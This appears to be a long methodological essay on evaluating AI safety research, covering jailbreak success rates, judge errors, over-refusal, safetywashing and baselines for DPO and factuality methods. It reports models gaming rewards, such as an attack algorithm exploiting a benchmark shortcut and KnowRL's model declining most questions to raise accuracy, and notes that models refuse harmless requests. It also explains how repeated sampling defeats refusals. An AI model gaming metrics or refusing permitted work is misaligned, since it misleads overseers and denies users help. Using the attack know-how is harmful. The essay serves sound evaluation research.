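Later work has questioned what this measures. *Co-citations in context* (2019) objects that the calculation of chance ignores the boundaries between disciplines. It also cites a 2014 study by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans in which three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. Some apparent novelty may therefore come from citing journals that cover many fields. Bibliographies may also be a poor record of where ideas come from. Researchers interviewed for *Creativity in Science and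 the Link to Cited References* (2018) traced the ideas in their landmark papers to practical problems and conversations with colleagues.

The measure does seem to be informative. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared two such scores with experts' descriptions of biomedical papers. The score derived from Uzzi et al. mostly agreed with the experts, but the other did not. Ke and colleagues reproduced the link between the measure and citations in a different database.

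There is conflicting evidence about the value of greater novelty. Among 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*, *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) found that those new only in their results received more citations than those new in theory, method and results together. But *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) found that papers with highly atypical combinations were the most likely to disrupt a field, meaning that later work cites them instead of their predecessors. Both findings rely on citations, which measure attention, and a much-cited method may still not work. A reviewer can conclude at most that a paper with conventional ingredients isn't necessarily unimportant.

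### A test for combinations

A combination of techniques is an advance if it outperforms its best component on held-out tests when both are tuned equally. Each condition rules out a common way of making a combination look better than it is.

A combination has to be compared with its best component, because almost anything beats a weak component or no method at all. Both have to be tuned equally, because tuning alone can produce large gains. In *Claudini*, tuning I-GCG's settings with Optuna cut its average loss from 3.43 to 2.51. An author who tuned only the new method could report a gain of that size and credit it to the combination.

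Held-out tests matter because optimisation favours whatever raises the score. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The held-out test should preferably also differ in kind from the development test. In *Claudini*, one of GPT-5.5's algorithms exploited a shortcut in the random-string task. It had the lowest loss of any agent's algorithm on held-out strings but did worse than the tuned old algorithms at prompt injection.

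Version 82 can serve as a worked example because *Claudini* gives held-out losses for it and for both of its parents, ADC and I-GCG with LSGM. Optuna tuned the old algorithms on only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the resulting settings were sometimes worse than the defaults on other models. The table therefore shows the better of the tuned and default results for each old algorithm.

| Model | Better parent | Best of all old algorithms | Version 82 |
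|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.47 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.35 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.25 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Version 82 passes the test on three models and fails on two, including Llama-2-7B, even though the agent spent 44 experiments on that model. Neither failure is visible in its average loss, which is 1.85 against 2.51 for the best tuned old algorithm. The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to version 82, because an attacker would not know in advance which old algorithm suited which model. Still, it is fairer to describe version 82 as an advance on some models than to call it an advance without qualification.

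If a method unrelated to the parents is stronger than they are, the combination has to beat that method too. On Gemma-7B, Version 82 easily beats both of its parents, but an unrelated old algorithm comes within 0.11 of it, which is far less than the variation between targets.

A combination should beat its best part on whatever the paper claims to improve, which need not be the main score. The case for DPO, for example, rests largely on its being simpler than RLHF. A combination that matches its best part at a tenth of the cost would also be an advance. This test doesn't show which part is responsible for a gain. To find that out, researchers need a factorial design, in which they try the parts in every combination.

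A new idea can fail the test and still deserve publication, provided the paper doesn't claim an effect it hasn't shown. ADC, for example, ranked only tenth among the old algorithms by average loss with default settings, and tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B made its average worse. A reviewer judging it by that ranking would have seen little reason to accept it, but it became the base of version 82.

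## Whether the reported number measures safety

*Claudini* compared attack algorithms by a loss calculated directly from the model's probabilities. Most safety scores also require someone to judge whether an answer was harmful, and they depend on which requests the researchers chose and how often they tried each one. Any of these choices can improve the score without making the model safer. Most of the evidence concerns attack success rates, but factuality metrics can be flawed too, and random controls can match some interpretability scores.

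### When the judge is wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers to harmful requests. One judge was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of such requests. The other three were small general-purpose language models that Gao instructed to grade the answers. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge identified. The last column is calculated from these figures.

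| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Larger models with better instructions would probably do better than these three. The HarmBench classifier does well on this dataset, but its developers built the dataset to validate it.

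In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected outputs that one automated judge had classified as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these outputs and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although they were told to count a willing answer as harmful even if its content was wrong. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were on average little more accurate than a coin toss. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers, but on as few as 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests.

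The coin-toss comparison overstates the problem somewhat. One judge had already flagged every output in the sample as harmful, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. But a success rate counts flagged outputs, and most of those here were false alarms. Correcting for them can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

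Judge errors do the most damage when they differ between the systems under comparison. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On system A, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the reported attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On system B, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the reported success rate is 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that A is safer. If the judge's two rates are known, the true success rate can be recovered by subtracting the false positive rate from the reported figure and dividing by the difference between the two rates. For A, that is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5.

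Both Gao and Schwinn et al. suggest the simpler correction of multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes the judge missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, it would lower the success rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, although the rate based on human judgments was 45%.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on 5.3 million outputs and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Judge errors can also make a new defence look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges raise more false alarms on circuit-breaker models than on the baselines.

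### Small and repetitive test sets

Commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. Suppose attacks succeed on 12% of 100 prompts against an undefended model and on 5% of another 100 against a defended one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.039.

The 95% interval is the difference of 7 percentage points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.7 to 14.7 points. It includes zero, so the defence may have had no effect. With 400 prompts in each condition, the same percentages would give an interval of 3.2 to 10.8 points.

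Testing both models on the same 100 prompts can give a clearer answer. Suppose twelve prompts succeed against the undefended model and five against the defended one. If those five are among the twelve, then seven prompts succeed only against the undefended model and none succeed only against the defended one. If the defence had no effect, a split that uneven, in either direction, would occur only once in 64 times. If the two sets of prompts don't overlap at all, the split is twelve to five, which is much weaker evidence. The success rates are 12% and 5% in both cases, so readers need the result for each prompt.

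Repetition makes a test set effectively smaller. If 500 prompts are 100 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings succeed or fail together, the test is no more precise than one with 100 prompts. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, is highly repetitive. They think this helps explain why simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense, work on models that do well on the usual tests.

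Some of the prompts used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about a model's safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. The prompts were written to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not.

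Beyer and colleagues also give two arguments for small datasets. Attacks take a lot of compute to run, and a large effect will show up even in a small sample. Fifty prompts are plenty to detect a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10%, but too few to reliably rank methods that differ by a few percentage points.

### The best of many results

An interval like the one above assumes that researchers tested one method once. If they tried many and reported the best, its score is partly luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best score will overstate that method's true performance by about 2.6 standard deviations. For a method with a true score of 50% on 100 prompts, one standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the best score would be about 63%. Even with ten methods, the expected overstatement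 is about 1.5 standard deviations.

When all the methods are tested on the same prompts, their scores share some of the noise, so the winner's lead is smaller. The bias also shrinks when the methods really differ in quality. Authors can remove it by giving the winner a held-out test, as Chen and colleagues did. The same reasoning applies to choosing among random seeds, saved versions of a model and settings, though authors often don't report how many they tried.

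### How many attempts an attacker gets

Jones and colleagues' formula for the probability of at least one failure among many queries also applies to repeated tries at a single prompt. If each of *K* independent tries succeeds with the same probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Both 2% and 87% are correct "attack success rates" for the same attack on the same model.

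Papers sometimes compare a success rate from many attempts with one from a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that one such comparison, in a 2023 paper, can't show which attack is better. The paper reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. For its own method, it sampled 392 answers to each request under various settings and kept the most promising. For GCG, it sampled one answer to each request.

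The average success rate on a single try isn't enough to calculate the success rate over many tries. Suppose 2% of prompts always work on one model and the rest never do, while on another model every prompt works 2% of the time. Both have a single-try rate of 2%, but with 100 tries per prompt, the first stays at 2% and the second reaches 87%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Llama 2. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, mostly left the single-try rate near 20%, but it gave many more prompts a small chance of working, so success over 49 tries rose.

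Repeating the same prompt is therefore a strong attack. Sending each of the 160 prompts to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one success for 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 60%. The 5-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new jailbreak that gets many tries should clearly beat plain repetition.

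Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of prompts after 100 tries each. This may be part of why the score for Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 tries per prompt, fell so far after correction.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. As Beyer and colleagues point out, a company might notice and block someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical requests, but nobody can block a person who runs the model on their own computer.

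### Refusing more

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of all kinds. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed 192 models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, tended to refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The correlations between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones ranged from −0.67 to −0.77.

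Some of those refusals may be reasonable. Beyer and colleagues object that OR-Bench includes ambiguous requests, such as one for an email resembling a phishing attempt "to understand the warning signs better". They prefer questions that no sensible policy would forbid, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. They also found that few papers on defences report results on harmless requests, although these tests are easy to run and need only one answer per prompt. Many papers report general capability benchmarks instead, but a model can keep its ability to solve mathematics problems and still refuse harmless requests.

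Some metrics reward indiscriminate caution directly. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69 (recall 1, precision 0.527). That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, is only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

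### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score may also go up because the model is more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such improvements as progress on safety, and proposes a way to detect it.

They began with models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks.

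Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the table below, every benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
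|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG attacks | Resists optimised jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
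| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that the strongly correlated safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, and recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

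One objection to this conclusion is that an improvement that comes from capability can still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. Ren and colleagues reply that if a property improves with scale anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is a reason to spend research effort elsewhere, but it doesn't make the improvement less real. Another objection is that the correlation could have a different cause. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly.

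For someone reviewing a technique, the more important objection is that a correlation across models doesn't show what happens when one model changes. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. It correlates at 0.955 with accuracy across chat models, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models. But they accept that it may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. They don't want to rely on researchers to hold the model constant, because researchers have dropped such norms before. A reviewer can still check whether a particular paper held the model constant. If it did, and capability scores didn't rise, a strong correlation across models is no reason to dismiss the result.

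A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### What later studies found

Later studies broadly support the warning but make a single correlation harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. When measured by accuracy, scores on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or simply because it reasons badly.

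They also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its similarity to other benchmarks better than the concept it was meant to measure did. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore reflect a shared format, since TruthfulQA and many capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Format can't explain all of the correlations, because MT-Bench uses open-ended conversation and still correlated strongly.

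The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores among seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is larger but still small. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low, but with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

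Some safety tests favor weak models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score on a test of scientific knowledge. The AgentHarm score alone can't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

Safety may not be a single quantity that one score can measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks. They needed three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, to explain 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so an average of the two would hide how a model scored on each.

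### From scores to harm

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 79%. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A model that stopped insulting people but still explained how to make a nerve agent could score better on many of the benchmarks that don't measure severity.

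Yu and colleagues also recommend considering how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates look similar for test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but hateful requests were almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. This assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts. It also ignores severity, and one answer that encourages self-harm may matter more than seven hateful ones.

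### What a paper has to disclose

A reader can use a reported safety score if the paper gives:

- a definition of the behaviour that counts as a failure, and the prompts themselves, or a sample if publishing them would be dangerous;
- the judge's name, version and instructions, and its error rates on hand-labelled outputs from each model and attack, including some that it didn't flag;
- the number of prompts, how the authors chose them, and an interval around each main result;
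- the number of attempts per prompt, the single-try rate, and what plain repetition achieves with the same number of attempts;
- how many methods or versions the authors tried, and the winner's score on fresh data;
- refusals of clearly harmless requests and scores on capability benchmarks, for the same model with and without the technique;
- the system prompt, temperature and other settings.

The settings can change the reported number considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable configurations, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. With no system prompt, it was 47%.

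Most of this takes little effort compared with running the attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence, which would be enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. A log of every attempt, with the prompt, the answer and the verdict, is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then apply a different judge or count successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

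## Comparing with strong baselines

A new technique is an advance only if it does something that properly tuned existing methods can't, so a good score means little if the baselines were weak or badly tuned.

### Choosing the opponents

Researchers should compare a new technique with the untouched model, the simplest method that might work and the best published method. Comparing it with the untouched model shows whether it does anything. Comparing it with the simplest method shows whether its added complexity is necessary. For a technique that changes behaviour, the simplest method might be a sentence in the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For a tool that detects deception, it might be a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the model's internal activity and compares the total with a threshold. Only a comparison with the best published method can show whether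 the technique goes beyond what people could already do.

Simple methods can be hard to beat. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4% accuracy, while direct preference optimization (DPO) reached only 49.1%. At 7 billion parameters, DPO did better, with 83.9% against 76.4% for fine-tuning. A paper on a new technique therefore needs to include the simple baseline at every model size it makes claims about.

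Every baseline should start from the same model as the new technique and get the same data, computing time and tuning effort. It should also have access to anything the technique uses when the model answers questions, such as document search.

Papers usually report the data and the starting model, but tuning effort is harder to see. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers commonly search over many settings for their own method, then compare its best version with a baseline at default settings.

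### How an untuned baseline creates a gain

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much the settings matter. They trained models of five sizes with DPO, varying β and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They rated the results in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess on which a lead of *d* points corresponds to a win probability of

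1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The 4B model scored about 295 points higher with the best settings than with the worst, so the better version should win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO raised the model's score by only 176 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 73.3%. With the worst settings, the model scored lower than it had at the start.

Suppose researchers rename DPO, tune it carefully and compare it with DPO run at the worst of these settings. They could report that the new method wins 84.5% of the time, a larger gain than DPO itself provided, although the two methods are identical.

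Borrowing settings from another paper can mean using the worst ones. Of nine combinations that Mahadik and colleagues tried on every model, the one that did best at 1.7B did worst at 4B. The best combination for one preference dataset was also the worst for another, at both 8B and 14B. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss, a standard shortcut, gave results that were on average about halfway between the best and the worst. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the 295 points may be due to luck.

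Unfair comparisons have exaggerated progress in other parts of machine learning. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined four years of papers on training networks to place similar images close together. The papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. One widely cited paper had used a newer network than its competitors. Before any of this training, the newer network scored 43.5% on a dataset of car photographs, against 33.9% for the older one. Most papers had also tuned their methods on the test set. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same automated tuning on separate data, most methods performed about equally well.

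### Rebuilding five factuality methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods meant to make a model's statements true more often. Each method had reported gains on a different combination of models, tests and judges. They first tried to reproduce each result in its original setting, then used each method to train a copy of the same model and ran the same tests on every copy.

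Most of the methods depend on software that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. Precision here is the share of claims with support. F1 combines precision with recall, which depends on how many supported claims the answer contains, so a model can't get a high F1 by saying almost nothing.

FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by precision. Its developers released no code. Amatya and colleagues retrained all four versions of the 70B model, using their own reward models and a newer judge, and found about half the published gain in factuality. The developers had also claimed that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness, because its answers won 51.2% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, but the retrained version won 37.7%.

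FactAlign trains a model on whole answers and single sentences labeled as desirable or undesirable according to their factuality. The model its developers released beat its starting point by 2.68 points of F1 (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15). When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose preference data the developers had mixed in, F1 fell by 2.64 points. The developers' own version without that data had also failed to improve. Ordinary preference training on the general data alone would therefore be an informative baseline.

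KnowRL trains a model by reinforcement learning on short questions, giving 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability *p*, an attempt scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. The published gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, reproduced. However, the accuracy figure leaves out questions the model declined, and the released model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. The obvious baseline is the original model with an instruction to answer only when it is sure.

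The main term of FactGRPO's reward is *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* is the number of those claims with support. Amatya and colleagues were limited to 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published run, and they trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), whereas the developers had trained the whole model. Precision barely rose in this smaller run.

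FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt and rewards the model for responding accordingly. The full system then corrects answers using retrieved documents. Amatya and colleagues had to omit the retrieval stage because its data were unavailable at the time. The developers reported a mean gain of about 10 points for the full system and 1.2 points without retrieval. A fair comparison would therefore be between the full system and the original model with the same retrieval stage.

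| Method | Quantity | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, lead over conventional training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against conventional training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1, retrained small model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
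| FAITH, no retrieval | Mean change in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Released code didn't always match the papers. KnowRL's configuration file sets a learning rate ten times the one in its paper, and every run at that rate ended with the model declining to answer at least 97% of questions.

### Five methods on one model

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned as an assistant. The table shows the percentage of all short questions that each version answered correctly, and the average precision of its long answers.

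| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies | Other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

No method significantly beat the untouched model overall. After the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, two results on biographies were significant. One was FAITH's precision, but FAITH's answers were usually a few words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the untouched model. The other was FactGRPO's F1 gain of 0.017, which was no longer significant when the researchers required 23 supported claims for a complete answer instead of 20.

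The simplest baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, also did well here. Four of the methods begin with this stage, and it alone scored within 0.7 percentage points of the whole pipeline on both sets of short questions. Differences on the long answers were also small and not significant.

### What the rewards and metrics missed

Some of the rewards favour things other than relevant facts. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. Nearly all the claims in this answer were true, and it scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. About 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. But that rate was at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers, so the short training run doesn't show that training on this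 reward made such claims more common.

FAITH's problem came from its training data, which consist of questions with very short answers. The average length of a biography fell from 274 words to 3 after the first stage of fine-tuning. FLAME's length-normalised reward was higher for the untouched model's answers than for those of the model FLAME had trained.

The common benchmark also gives credit for irrelevant claims, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length. When the researchers switched from web search to Wikipedia to check biographies, precision fell by about 20 points, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untouched model to above it. Using a different judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA. These shifts are larger than most differences between the methods, so their ranking in the table means little.

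Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the software was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understates precision.

### How far the reproduction goes

The reproduction favored the untouched model, whereas unequal comparisons usually favor the new method. It tested several of the new methods at less than full strength. FactGRPO had a tenth of its published training, FAITH lacked its retrieval stage, and every method in the common comparison trained only a LoRA adapter. FLAME is supposed to learn from the model's own answers, but in the common comparison it learned from an older 70B model's answers. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

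The results for FactGRPO and FAITH are therefore weak evidence about what those methods do at full strength. The KnowRL result is much stronger evidence because it comes from the developers' own released model and test. It shows that the reported improvement consists mostly of declining to answer. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting point, and the gain persisted when the researchers changed the source of evidence. That establishes a real effect on one model, but an existing method might have produced the same effect.

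### DPO and its successors

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss function, and many of their papers report that the replacement is better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven of these replacements, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method.

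One result shows what tuning can do to a ranking. ASFT, one of the seven, originally had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task from about 44% to 87%. DPO scored 91%. Against the original ASFT, DPO would have led by 47 points, and against the tuned version it led by 4. (Adding a setting does change the method, so the original ASFT's developers could not have found this by tuning alone.)

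They conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This is roughly right for an 8B Llama model. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests, DPO scored 19.0% and the best method, SimPO, scored 21.5%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. But on Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on the same test, while IPO, another successor to DPO, scored only 15.9%. That difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, although IPO scored higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval, a similar test.

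The form of the loss made a more consistent difference. Pairwise methods, including DPO, SimPO and IPO, consider only how much higher the model scores the preferred answer than the rejected one. Pointwise methods raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. On the 8B model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, which would happen by chance one time in 70 if the distinction didn't matter. The same pattern appeared on Mistral 7B, but there was little difference on the easy summarisation task or with a 3B model on the harder requests. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods keep working on pairs the model has already learned, which matters only when the model has some spare capacity but not plenty.

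A broader comparison reached a similar conclusion about DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms on summarisation and on helpful, harmless conversation. Each algorithm had a fixed computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings, which the researchers chose after consulting the methods' inventors. DPO and IPO finished in the leading group, together with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The models had only 2B parameters, and the judge used to calculate win rates was right about 70% of the time. The best learning rate was also often the lowest one tested, so some algorithms might have improved with a wider search.

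Using the same settings for every method does not tune them equally. Li trained 20 variants, including plain DPO, five times each on the 1.5B model. None significantly beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower. But Li set β to 0.1 for every variant. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, which makes the quantity that β multiplies much smaller, and Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values between 1.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. Its poor result may therefore reflect the setting more than the method. However, SimPO came first at 7B with the same β, 2 points ahead of DPO.

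Li's results also suggest that these rankings don't extend far beyond the training task. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on school mathematics differed by 0.54 points on competition mathematics.

Ahrabian and colleagues trained models on safety and helpfulness data and compared DPO with SimPO and with LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by length. The three had similar scores at their best settings, although SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% when both used their best settings to 44.3% when both used weaker settings, at the 75th percentile of their runs. The researchers conclude that SimPO and LN-DPO are easier to tune, which is a real advantage for anyone who can do only a few runs. However, they tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and only five values of DPO's β, which gave SimPO more chances at a lucky best result.

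These comparisons don't reproduce most of the claimed ranking. Plain DPO performs close to the best methods on the larger models. The remaining differences are that pairwise losses do better on some tasks, SimPO produces shorter answers, and some methods are easier to tune than others.

### A fair comparison on a small budget

Small groups can fairly object that they can't repeat studies like these. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare three methods, and Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 for DPO alone. If reviewers demanded searches on that scale, only large companies could publish new methods.

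A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning both methods, but that effort can be small. A group that tries eight settings for its own method can try eight for the baseline. Reporting the median result as well as the best then shows what someone with little time for tuning should expect, and gives credit to a method that works without much tuning.

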